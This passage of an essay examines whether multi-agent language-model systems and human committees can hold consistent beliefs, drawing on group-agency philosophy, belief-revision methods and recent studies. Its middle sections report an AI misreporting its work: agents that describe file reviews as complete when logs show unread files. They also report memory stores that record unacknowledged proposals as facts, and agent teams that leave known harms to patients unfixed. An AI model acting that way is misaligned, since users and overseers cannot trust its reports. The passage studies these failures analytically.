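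In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say the absurd sentence in each. Separately, they asked which situation she was probably in, given that she had said it. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes that it isn't. Many of the models judged that she would never say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" there, yet named that situation as a likely explanation when she did say it. Among models that reasoned first, this happened in 27 to 58 per cent of the situations they had ruled out, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also mentioned Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling a rule about these sentences rather than working out what Robin believed.

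The mismatch is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. A listener who hears something nobody ought to say still has to find the least unlikely explanation, and a person might well settle on Robin's fear of heights. If the inconsistency is real, it fits the compartment view, because the model would be using one standard to predict what Robin says and another to interpret it. Either way, the experiment concerns beliefs that models ascribe to Robin, so it can't show whether a model believes its own assertions.

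A company could test whether a subagent's outputs express a stable belief. After the subagent has written "supplier S passed its audit" in the shared store, the company could give it the same inspection report in a fresh context and ask how likely it is that S passed. If the answer is 30 per cent, the two outputs together amount to "S passed, but I don't believe it did". The coordinating model would not detect the conflict, because it reads only the store.

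## Whether a system of many language models can be treated as one believer

Even if every model in the purchasing system has stable beliefs, the system as a whole might not. Each subagent could be as predictable as the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, while the system's purchase orders depended on whichever report arrived last. We have to test the whole system to find out whether it believes that supplier S is approved.

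### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for collective agency. A group passes if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as those of one rational agent with a goal. The predictions must also hold when someone intervenes, for instance by changing what some members want.

The test relies on causal abstraction. A detailed model of a group describes every member and how each responds to the others, while a simple model describes only the group. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both predict the same effects of interventions. Suppose someone changes "passed" to "failed" in S's audit report. We could trace every message between the subagents and find that the system holds the order. A simple model, in which one believer changes its mind about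 the audit, should also predict that the system holds the order.

A group can have a goal that none of its members has. In one kind of learning program, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's only goal is to get a high prediction from the critic. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the two together behave exactly like a single agent that maximises the reward.

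Sharing a goal isn't enough, however. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets two points if both choose 1, one point if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both. But if both agents are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep choosing 0.

Jørgensen and colleagues tried the test on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen's benefit is

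U = aq − bq² − dQ²

Here q is the pollution from the citizen's own country, Q is the total from all five, and a, b and d vary between citizens. The simulation lowered a for many citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. The simple model treated each country as one agent with a formula of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences affect their country's preferences. The researchers tested its predictions on 500 new examples and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the result without any intervention.

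| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error, country as one agent | Error, baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism | maximises its citizens' total benefit, with payments that give them a reason to be honest | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | follows one citizen picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

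Under the random dictator, a rational person makes every decision, but the person changes each time, so no single set of preferences fits the country. Under the first rule, adding up the citizens' formulas gives another formula of the same form, so treating the country as one agent was bound to work in principle. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its result is more informative than the first rule's.

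The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores every intervention. The neural network also needs information about how the preferences of all 1,000 citizens have changed, so it is hardly a way to understand a group without looking at its members. Moen could fairly say that the explanation still depends on the citizens.

These were simulated voters who followed formulas, not language models. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only as a future application, such as checking whether two models meant to oppose each other in a debate are colluding. The test also concerns goals more than stored beliefs, since the simulated countries have preferences for more or less pollution but no written claims that could contradict one another.

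A company could adapt the test to beliefs by changing "passed" to "failed" in the audit results for 100 suppliers and seeing whether the system's orders, payment schedules and reports to managers all change as one believer's would. If only the orders changed, the audit results would belong to a compartment that the rest of the system doesn't use. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a language-model system.

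### What models prefer alone and what they settle on together

What the members say they think can be a poor guide to what the group will do, even though it is much easier to find out. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which studies a naming game in which two randomly chosen players each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each player remembers only its last five encounters. The rules don't require the whole group to agree, but nearly every group ends up using one word.

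All the players in a group were copies of one model. To simulate large groups with less computation, Flint and colleagues first recorded how likely the model was to pick each word after each of the 1,365 histories a player could remember. The simulated players then picked words with those probabilities.

In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the model's initial preference and sometimes created a preference where the model had been neutral. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Llama 3.1 on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more copies tended to settle on "gay". Four models began with nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but groups of copies settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two.

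The outcome also depended on the size of the group. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 59.9 per cent of runs, groups of ten in 72.0 per cent, groups of 100 in 98.1 per cent, and groups of 1,000 essentially always. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about 10,000 players, depending on the model and the words.

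A company therefore can't learn what its interacting subagents will settle on by questioning one fresh copy of the model, and a trial with three subagents may be a misleading guide to a system with a hundred. The members still explain the result, since Flint and colleagues could predict what very large groups would do from the recorded probabilities alone. But those probabilities describe how a model responds to 1,365 different histories, far more than anyone would learn by asking for its opinion.

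The choice of word is a convention, though, and neither word is true or false. Unlike a player in the naming game, a subagent that has read an inspection report has a reason to resist the majority. Flint and colleagues also picked word pairs known to be prone to bias, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

Some subagents may not be independent enough to have views of their own. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that many systems described as "multi-agent" lack features the term traditionally implies, such as autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. A subagent that runs once on the coordinating model's instructions and then stops is more like a step in a program than a member of a committee. If so, a conflict between the reports of two such subagents isn't a disagreement between two believers. That would rule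 out treating these subagents as the believers, but the system might not be a believer either.

### Contradictions between subagents

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how often a system detects a contradiction when its subagents read different documents. They planted 73 numerical conflicts in the files for 11 legal review tasks. For example, two documents might give different revenue figures for the same company and year. Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, did each task twice and wrote reports warning of any problems. In one condition, a single model did all the work. In another, the model could create subagents but did not have to. In the third, only subagents could read the documents, and the coordinating model had to rely on what they passed on.

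| Share of 438 chances to catch a conflict | One model | Subagents optional | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The coordinating model received both | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Systems that had to use subagents read more of the evidence, but most of it never reached the coordinating model. A subagent that sees only one of two conflicting revenue figures has no reason to mention it. When one subagent had read both figures, the systems flagged 34.2 per cent of the conflicts in their reports, compared with 22.5 per cent for a single model on the same cases. When different subagents had read the two figures, the systems flagged 10.0 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for a single model.

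Even when both figures reached the coordinating model, the report often failed to flag the conflict. It flagged 72.2 per cent of conflicts when one subagent had supplied both figures, but only 17.1 per cent when they came from separate subagents. The second percentage is based on only 35 cases, and the coordinating model may not always have had both figures in its context at the same time. If it did, these failures are the kind that Cherniak thought would make us doubt whether someone had the beliefs at all.

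Because Zhang and colleagues planted the conflicts, their figures don't measure how often conflicts arise naturally. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, which examines six systems in which models discuss medical questions, often in roles such as radiologist or surgeon. In an automated audit of 14,400 cases, agents left mutually exclusive claims unresolved in 9.33 per cent. Where the audit could compare rounds of discussion, the system contradicted its own earlier view in 18.53 per cent of cases. Medical experts rejected 48 of 200 sampled failures from the audit, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

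In another 5.48 per cent of cases, the agents agreed on an answer for incompatible reasons. In one case, three specialist agents chose the same option but used conflicting rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the coordinating agent dismissed the conflict as a difference in terminology. The system had a clear answer but no coherent reason for it, much like the Supreme Court in the Tidewater case.

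No one seems to have published a measurement of how often majority votes among language models are inconsistent on logically connected questions. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) is a theoretical paper that extends work on such votes to claims about what is possible or necessary. Studies of voting among models usually measure accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026), for example, reports that the best panel of three model judges was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes.

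Shared opinions should at least make inconsistent majorities rarer. Suppose three models vote on the hiking committee's questions, and each is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent sets of views. The majority is inconsistent only if one model votes like Ann, one like Ben and one like Cleo. This can happen in six ways, so the probability is 6 × (1/4)³, or about 9.4 per cent. If each model instead votes like Ann 90 per cent of the time, and like Ben or Cleo 5 per cent of the time each, the probability falls to 6 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1.4 per cent. Both calculations assume that the models vote independently and that each is consistent. Qwen's answers about negation give us reason to doubt the assumption of consistency.

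Making each model consistent wouldn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system in which a logic program checks each agent's private beliefs before the agent acts. Ann, Ben and Cleo would each pass such a check.

### Reports that conflict with the record

A system's reports to its users can also contradict its own records. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with logs of what they had read. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the model and any subagents it used read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs, the report described the review as complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention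 the gap.

These conflicts are tacit, because no log contains "I did not read file 12". A reader can infer it only by comparing the list of files with the record of what the system read. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for runs that touched every file. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so it is probably less common in easier work.

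Requiring models to use subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report didn't mention the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. It's hard to say whether such a system believes it has read everything. If we asked it to finish any remaining work and it went straight to the unread files, its actions would be better evidence of what it believed than its report.

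Long-term stores have similar problems. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of the stores of two personal assistants. One, Hermes, kept outdated values in 27 to 47 per cent of cases after a revision. When the stores included a proposal the user had never acknowledged, it appeared as an established fact 86 to 100 per cent of the time. These entries conflict with the conversation, but not necessarily with anything else in the store. For example, an outdated value has no conflicting entry if the assistant never recorded the new one.

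*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a more direct test. Two programs write conflicting values for each of 100 facts, one after the other or simultaneously, and the testers check whether the shared memory store marks the older value as replaced. This measures how the store handles deliberately created conflicts. Nobody seems to have published how often the claims that subagents write during ordinary work contradict one another.

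### How conflicts grow with the store

We don't have a measured rate of contradiction, but an assumed one can show how quickly contradictions might build up. A store of 1,000 claims contains 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs. If one pair in 100,000 is contradictory, we should expect about five contradictory pairs. If the pairs are also independent of each other, the probability of finding none is about 0.7 per cent. At the same rate, a store of 10,000 claims would have about 500 contradictory pairs.

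That last figure is probably too high, because the rate is unlikely to stay the same as the store grows. Most pairs of claims are about different things and can't conflict. Suppose the purchasing system's 1,000 claims consist of ten about each of 100 suppliers, and only claims about the same supplier can contradict each other. There are then 4,500 pairs that could conflict, so five contradictions amount to one in every 900. Doubling the store has different effects depending on what the company adds:

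| Contents of the store | Claims | Pairs about the same supplier | Expected contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 suppliers, 10 claims each | 1,000 | 4,500 | 5 |
| 200 suppliers, 10 claims each | 2,000 | 9,000 | 10 |
| 100 suppliers, 20 claims each | 2,000 | 19,000 | 21 |

A company should therefore worry more about assigning a second team of subagents to the same suppliers than about adding new suppliers. The calculation also leaves out conflicts among three or more claims, such as the one over S. Like the inconsistency measures discussed earlier, it doesn't show which conflicts matter.

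The best measurement of inconsistency in a large shared store is of Wikipedia, which people wrote. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues took a random sample of 700 facts from English Wikipedia for *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025). Their program flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent with something else in Wikipedia, and people confirmed 23 of them. They estimate that at least 3.3 per cent of Wikipedia's facts contradict another, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. This is a rate per fact, so it can't replace the one in 100,000 above, which is a rate per pair. But the imaginary store's five contradictory pairs would involve at most ten of its 1,000 claims, or 1 per cent, so Wikipedia is probably less consistent. Wikipedia has tens of millions of contradictory facts by this estimate, and people still rely on it every day.

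### Contradictions that reach an action

People can rely on Wikipedia partly because most of its contradictions make no difference to what they do. We can call a contradiction dormant as long as a system would act the same way whichever of the conflicting claims it used. A contradiction reaches action when the system does something it would not have done if it had used the other claim.

A contradiction can go unnoticed for a long time. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes four agents searching software documentation for contradictions. At step 2, one of them recorded that an installer had shrunk from 960 to 400 megabytes. At step 218, another read that the new size was 720 megabytes, searched the shared store and found the first agent's message. A single agent given the same task missed the conflict. This is one illustrative case, so we can't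 infer from it how often shared stores help in this way.

Majority voting can also leave contradictions unresolved. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vote selects an answer without recording which claims are still in dispute, so the same conflict can return with the next question.

But a contradiction can affect what a system does without anyone noticing it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the coordinating model often received only one of two conflicting figures. If it had used that figure to value a company, the conflict would have affected the valuation even though no model had seen both figures. Conversely, a contradiction in the records of a supplier that closed years ago will be dormant even if everyone knows about it.

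*When Memory Lies* (2026) measures the harm caused by acting on outdated information. Agents moved through a simulated world with deadly holes, using outdated stored information about its layout. When GPT-4o relied on this information, it reached its goal in 14.4 per cent of runs and died in 74.4 per cent. With no stored information, it reached its goal in 28.8 per cent and died in 28.0 per cent. Runs in which agents relied on their memory and died took about half as many steps as successful runs, because the agents headed straight for places that the old map showed as safe.

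These agents were in serious danger, but anyone who knew what the old map showed could predict where they would go, which is good evidence that they believed the map. Similarly, if the purchasing system always follows an outdated audit report and ignores the vendor list, it believes that S is approved, however harmful the mistake. If it follows whichever subagent happens to finish first, the company has a random dictator, meaning that one subagent selected by chance decides for the whole system.

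## Who must repair a contradiction, and how

If a company doesn't want its orders to depend on which subagent finishes first, it needs someone or something to repair the conflict over supplier S. Whoever or whatever does this must notice that the audit report, the approval rule and the vendor list can't all be right, and then choose which one to give up. A person with conflicting beliefs does both jobs and is at fault if they do neither. In a group, the jobs may belong to different members. An auditor can find a contradiction in a firm's accounts without having the authority to change them, and the director who has that authority and the duty to use it may never see the accounts.

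The purchasing system could be in the same position. The subagent that read the inspection report can't detect the conflict, because it has never read the vendor list. The coordinating model may have all three sentences but no permission to edit the list. The purchasing manager could edit it, and will be held responsible for a bad order, but doesn't read the shared store. So we have to ask separately who can detect a contradiction, who has the authority to resolve it, and who is required to do so.

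### The straw vote

Pettit's proposal for committees is to treat every majority verdict as a straw vote, meaning a vote that the group can later revise. Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, reproduces the procedure, which has ten steps:

1. The committee votes on each issue as it comes up and keeps a record of the results.
2. After each vote, it checks the new judgement against the record.
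3. If they conflict, the new judgement and the earlier ones it conflicts with all become candidates for reversal.
4. The committee identifies these judgements and considers how to resolve the conflict.
5. It votes on which of them it would be best to revise.
6. It votes again on the proposition it has picked.
7. If the result changes, the new verdict replaces the old one.
8. If the result stays the same, the committee goes back to step 3.
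9. If this looks hopeless, it tries to quarantine the inconsistency, so that the conflict and the decisions it affects cause no trouble elsewhere.
10. If it can't do that, perhaps because those decisions are too important to its aims, it has to admit defeat on the issue, and may even disband.

Suppose the hiking committee accepts on Monday that the pass is open and on Tuesday that the hut has beds, then on Wednesday rejects the claim that both are true. At step 5, each member might name the judgement they were outvoted on, as the journal's editors would. But suppose Ann points out that the only evidence about the beds is a month-old web page. She and Ben choose to reconsider the beds, and this time she votes with him. The committee now accepts that the pass is open and the hut is full, which is consistent with Wednesday's vote.

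Steps 5 and 6 need separate votes because Ann could think the judgement about the beds is the weakest of the three and still believe it. The second vote would then change nothing, and the committee would have to try again.

The club could quarantine the conflict by leaving all three verdicts on record but planning no trip that needs both the pass and the hut. It could still run day walks over the pass and send members to the hut by the valley road. If the club existed only to make this one trip, a quarantine would leave it with nothing to do.

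The procedure makes detection routine and gives the majority authority to resolve conflicts, but it doesn't explain why any particular member should change their vote. Pettit says that groups with a purpose are under great pressure to be consistent, because they can't achieve much otherwise. In *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, Roth (2014) suggests reading this pressure as a practical demand that members face when they decide what to do, and says that Pettit then needs to explain why it is rational for each of them to go along with it.

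Ann has a reason to compromise if she cares more about the group deciding on the trip than about having her own opinion recorded. Cleo may not have one if she thinks the trip is dangerous. Step 6 makes compromise easier because members vote on how the group should judge the proposition, so Ann can vote to change the club's position without pretending to have changed her mind.

### When earlier judgements always win

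A simpler method is the sequential priority rule. The group puts its questions in order and votes on each one unless its earlier verdicts already settle the answer. It never contradicts itself, because it never votes on a question where a vote could cause a contradiction. But the outcome can depend entirely on the order. The hiking committee could take its three questions in six different orders:

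| Order of questions | Decided by vote | Deduced | Whose view wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, "p and q", or q, p, "p and q" | yes to p, yes to q | yes to "p and q" | Ann's |
| p, "p and q", q, or "p and q", p, q | yes to p, no to "p and q" | no to q | Ben's |
| q, "p and q", p, or "p and q", q, p | yes to q, no to "p and q" | no to p | Cleo's |

Anyone who knows how the members will vote can choose the result by setting the agenda. Pettit's main objection is that the rule is too rigid. When people realise that their beliefs imply a further claim, it is sometimes sensible to give up one of those beliefs rather than accept the claim. A committee that follows the rule can't reopen the question, even if the hut's warden phones to say that no beds are left.

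Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, mentions another problem, which he credits to Cathal O'Madagain. Choosing the order of the questions is itself a group decision, and it may depend on other decisions that also need an order. In practice a group can avoid this regress by taking questions as they arise, but then whose views prevail depends on chance.

A group could keep most of the rule's speed by authorising one member or a small subcommittee to review the record and reverse any judgement in it. If Ann had this job, she could respond to the warden's call at once. The result would no longer depend on the agenda, and everyone would know who was at fault if a contradiction remained. But because the result would depend on Ann, the committee would give up the equal treatment of members, which is one of the conditions in List and Pettit's impossibility theorem.

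### Why following the evidence may not be enough

Perhaps a group with careful members doesn't need such a procedure. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has argued that people who believe only what their evidence supports will be consistent without having to aim for it. If the same evidence can't support both a claim and its negation, they will never believe both.

Lara Buchak and Pettit argued in 2015 that this fails for groups. Hedden, who disagrees with them, reports their view that a group learns about the world through its members, so the members' opinions are its evidence. If the committee accepts whatever most of its members believe, it follows its evidence on every question and still contradicts itself, even if Ann, Ben and Cleo each judged their own evidence perfectly. So coherence must be a separate requirement on the group, and the members have to attend to it as well as to the evidence.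 Buchak and Pettit think this also casts doubt on Kolodny's view of individuals.

A critic could deny that the committee has broken any genuine requirement. The preface and lottery paradoxes suggest that inconsistent beliefs can be reasonable, so the committee's may be too. Buchak and Pettit answer that their argument needs only a weak requirement, restricted to simple claims such as p and q, and that the same problem arises with "if p then q". A critic who rejects even this requirement must say that nothing is wrong with the committee's three verdicts, although the committee can't use them to decide about the trip.

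Hedden prefers to change what counts as a group's evidence. He holds that only truths can be evidence. Any two of the committee's three verdicts imply that the third is false, so at most two are true, and the committee's evidence can never support all three. His theory also requires that a given body of evidence supports only one attitude to each claim, which many philosophers deny. A more practical problem is that the theory doesn't help Ann, Ben and Cleo find out which verdict is false. Hedden accepts this. He separates the question of what a group ought to believe from that of which voting rules or other mechanisms it should use, and he leaves the second question open.

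He also leaves open how a group's evidence depends on its members' evidence. The group's evidence might include whatever any member has, or only what most members have. If it includes only what most members have, the purchasing system would have almost no evidence about S, because only one subagent read each document. If it includes whatever any member has, the system has all three documents, but something still has to combine them.

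Hedden's view suggests that each entry in the store should name its source. Instead of "S passed its audit", which may be false, an entry could read "The inspection report records that S passed its audit". That is true even if the inspector made a mistake, and it doesn't conflict with an entry about what the vendor list contains. A store written this way would contain fewer contradictions. The system would still have to decide whether S is approved, but the entries would identify which documents to compare.

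### Can a group organise its own repairs?

Townsend thinks Pettit's account of how groups become agents is circular. He begins with a case where majorities conflict but nobody needs to repair anything. A television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Most say yes, but most also want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and most want to keep *Mad Men*. The station has a scheduling problem, but the viewers haven't contradicted themselves, because they aren't a group with a view. If they pooled their money and bought the station, the problem would become theirs.

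Pettit says that a collection of people becomes a group agent when they start reasoning as a group, for instance by adopting the straw vote. Townsend asks who takes this step, since the group could take it only if it were already an agent, and it is unclear how separate individuals could intend to take it together. Pettit answers that people can act jointly without being a group agent, as long as each intends that they achieve something together and they all know this. They could jointly set up goals and procedures, and the procedures would then produce a group agent.

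Townsend replies that members can't intend to reason as a group in this way, because doing so turns them into parts of the group's machinery. He compares it to discovering entirely by accident that one's partner is having an affair. People can hope for that but can't intend it, because acting on the intention would mean the discovery was no accident.

The comparison isn't convincing, because agreeing to abide by a vote doesn't defeat its own aim the way trying to make an accidental discovery does. Jurors and chess players bind themselves to rules and still act for their own reasons when they follow them. A group could also develop gradually. Ann might fix the committee's first contradiction herself, and Ben the next one, until the members come to expect that someone will. Townsend's tentative solution is that recognition by outsiders helps to make a group an agent. This fits well with gradual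 development, since members are more likely to start checking their minutes if outsiders hold the group to what it says.

Szigeti thinks the group itself never needs to reason. He accepts that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds, and that its views can be irrational. But he argues that only individuals can repair those views, because reasons guide actions and, as even Pettit agrees, individuals carry out everything a group does. So a reason for the group to remove a contradiction must be a reason for some individual. Szigeti calls these reasons "group-regarding" and thinks people have them because they care about the group's aims. If a tenure committee uses the straw vote and fails to remove a contradiction because nobody will change their position, he would blame the members, either equally or according to how good their reasons for refusing were.

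This is a sensible way to assign blame in a committee, but it doesn't show that the group isn't reasoning, because the members' actions could be both their own reasoning and part of the group's. The argument is also harder to apply to the purchasing system, because Szigeti is writing about groups of people, who are clearly agents. If a subagent is only a step in a program, it has no reasons of its own and can't be the individual who does the reasoning. In that case, either the whole system repairs its contradictions or the people who run it do.

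### Methods from computer science

Computer scientists have worked on the same problem for decades, and their best-known theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes its basic operations. Expansion adds a claim even if that causes a contradiction. Contraction removes a claim. Revision adds a claim and gives up whatever is necessary to stay consistent. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) explains that the guiding principle is to change as little as possible.

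Suppose the purchasing system has accepted the audit result and the approval rule, and then reads in the vendor list that S is not approved. To revise its beliefs, it must first stop believing that S is approved. The audit result and the rule together imply that claim, so the system must also give up one of them. AGM's general principles don't determine which one. The company would have to supply a ranking, and it would probably rank the rule higher, because the approvals of many other suppliers depend on it.

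Camargo (2026) notes in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that a believer in AGM accepts any new claim that could be true, however badly it conflicts with earlier beliefs. This reverses the sequential priority rule but has a similar weakness, because the result depends on the order in which the system reads its documents. If it reads the vendor list last, it ends up believing that S is not approved. If it reads the list first and the audit report last, it must believe the report and may give up the list. A program that prefers newer information should therefore compare the dates of the documents, not the times when its subagents read them.

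Belief merging combines several sources at once, so their order doesn't matter. For each possible situation, one common method counts how many basic facts would have to be different for each source to be right, then picks the situation with the smallest total. For the hiking committee, the situation in which the pass is open and the hut has beds matches Ann's view and differs from Ben's and Cleo's by one fact each, for a total of two. The other situations have totals of three or four, so the club should go. But someone has to decide which facts to count, and that choice can change the result. If "the pass is open and the hut has beds" counts as a third fact, Ann's, Ben's and Cleo's situations tie with a total of four each.

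For supplier S, three situations tie with a total penalty of one, each with exactly one document wrong. Suppose the company trusts the vendor list more than the other documents and doubles the penalty for contradicting it. Two situations then tie for the lowest total. S isn't approved in either, but it passed its audit in one and failed in the other. The system can therefore hold the order without determining whether the audit report or the rule is wrong.

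Truth maintenance, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, records the reason for every claim, so that a program can withdraw whatever depended on a mistake. The purchasing system's records might look like this:

| Entry | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | S passed its audit | inspection report |
| B | Suppliers that passed are approved | company rules |
| C | S is approved | A and B |
| D | The system may order from S | C |
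| E | S is not approved | vendor list |

C contradicts E. The program traces the conflict back to A, B and E, and flags them for staff to check. Suppose the inspector has withdrawn the report. The program marks A as unsupported, then C, which has lost one of the two claims it needs, and then D. It keeps B, so the other suppliers' approvals still stand. If a director had also given S an exemption, C would have a second reason and stay supported, and the program would still report the conflict with E. If the vendor list turned out to be wrong instead, the program would mark only E as unsupported.

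In 1986, Johan de Kleer developed a version that labels each claim with the sets of assumptions that support it. C would depend on A and B together, and the program would record that A, B and E can't all be used at once. It could then work out what follows if the audit and the rule are right, and separately what follows if the list is right. This is like Lewis's compartments, except that the program keeps a record of which combinations conflict.

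Truth maintenance doesn't decide which assumption to give up, and it works only if the recorded reasons are correct. When the program in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) had the correct links between claims, it found every claim that a retraction affected, directly or indirectly, in under a microsecond. Getting the links is much harder when the claims are ordinary sentences. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to the memory of language-model agents, but its tests use links that annotators supplied, and it leaves extracting links from text to future work. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts the reasons, but its input includes only part of the memory store.

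A log of what a model read is a poor record of what its output depends on. A subagent may read forty entries before it writes a sentence that depends on two of them, and *MemShift* (2026) notes that such a log only approximates the real dependencies. *TRACE* (2026) uses a scanner to propose many possible conflicts and a verifier to check each one. For example, a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel plan, but a change of destination may invalidate a recommendation based on the old one. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so some links will be missed. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that mistakes about dependencies can also cause unnecessary revisions.

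### Who should do the repair in a language-model system?

The subagent that wrote a claim is well placed to check it because it has read the source. But it usually can't tell that the claim needs checking, and it may have stopped running by the time another subagent writes a conflicting one.

The coordinating model can hold an order until someone resolves the conflict, but only if it receives information about both sides, and Zhang and colleagues found that it often doesn't. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to use subagents, it flagged 10.3 per cent of the planted conflicts in its reports, compared with 15.8 per cent when it worked alone. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the share rose slightly with required subagents, from 15.8 to 17.8 per cent. Neither model was close to reliable in either arrangement.

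A memory manager is a program or model that controls the shared memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a system called Memory-R1 in which only the manager may change the memory. This gives one part of the system clear authority over changes and lets it compare each new claim with the existing ones.

The best evidence for this approach comes from LatticeMind, which Zhou and colleagues built. It first uses simple rules to look for mechanical conflicts, such as two plans that need the same resource at the same time. A language model then handles conflicts that depend on meaning. On 75 questions with conflicting sources, LatticeMind chose the right answer 97 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a single model that read all the evidence and 61 per cent for the best of three alternatives (majority voting, debate and a model acting as judge). Zhou and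 colleagues had replaced the sources' names with neutral labels, so LatticeMind couldn't just favour whichever source was called authoritative. Removing either the rules or the language model's reconciling step lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points.

LatticeMind also keeps the losing claim and marks it as contested or superseded. This sort of quarantine lets the system return to the claim if the winner turns out to be wrong. But the researchers knew that every question contained a conflict, so the test shows how well the system chooses between conflicting claims, not how well it would find them among thousands of supplier records. The test also used only one model, Qwen3-Max.

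No published test seems to compare these methods with repair by a human operator. An operator can phone the inspector, which perhaps none of the subagents can do, and has the authority to change the company's rules. But an operator can't read everything in a large store, and so depends on the system to flag conflicts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, even the arrangement that worked best overall flagged fewer than a quarter of them. For now, a company can reasonably expect an operator to make good decisions only about the conflicts that the system flags.

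### Making one agent responsible

Even a subagent that notices a problem may leave it for others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility in teams of Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole task or a manager divided it among eight coders.

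The instructions contained two goals: to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases, and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. These can't both be met. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average would be at least $1,445. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how many cases each program caught, and tried several changes to the basic team. Across all five models, the estimated gains over that team were:

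| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share of gain explained by testing, finding and trying to fix harm |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

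The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Teams without a lead were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it would harm patients. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the coders review one another's work. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the task, seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more.

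On a second task, recommending news articles, the team again tended to do worse than a single agent, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. Of the five models, Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis (59 points) and the smallest on news (3 points), so a company can't assume that a model whose team behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

These results bear on consistency only indirectly. The two goals and the facts about the patients form an inconsistent set, like the three sentences about S. The safety lead changed which goal the team gave up but didn't remove the inconsistency. A lead responsible for costs might have pushed the other way and let more patients go untreated. Srinivasan and colleagues also didn't count contradictions in what the agents wrote.

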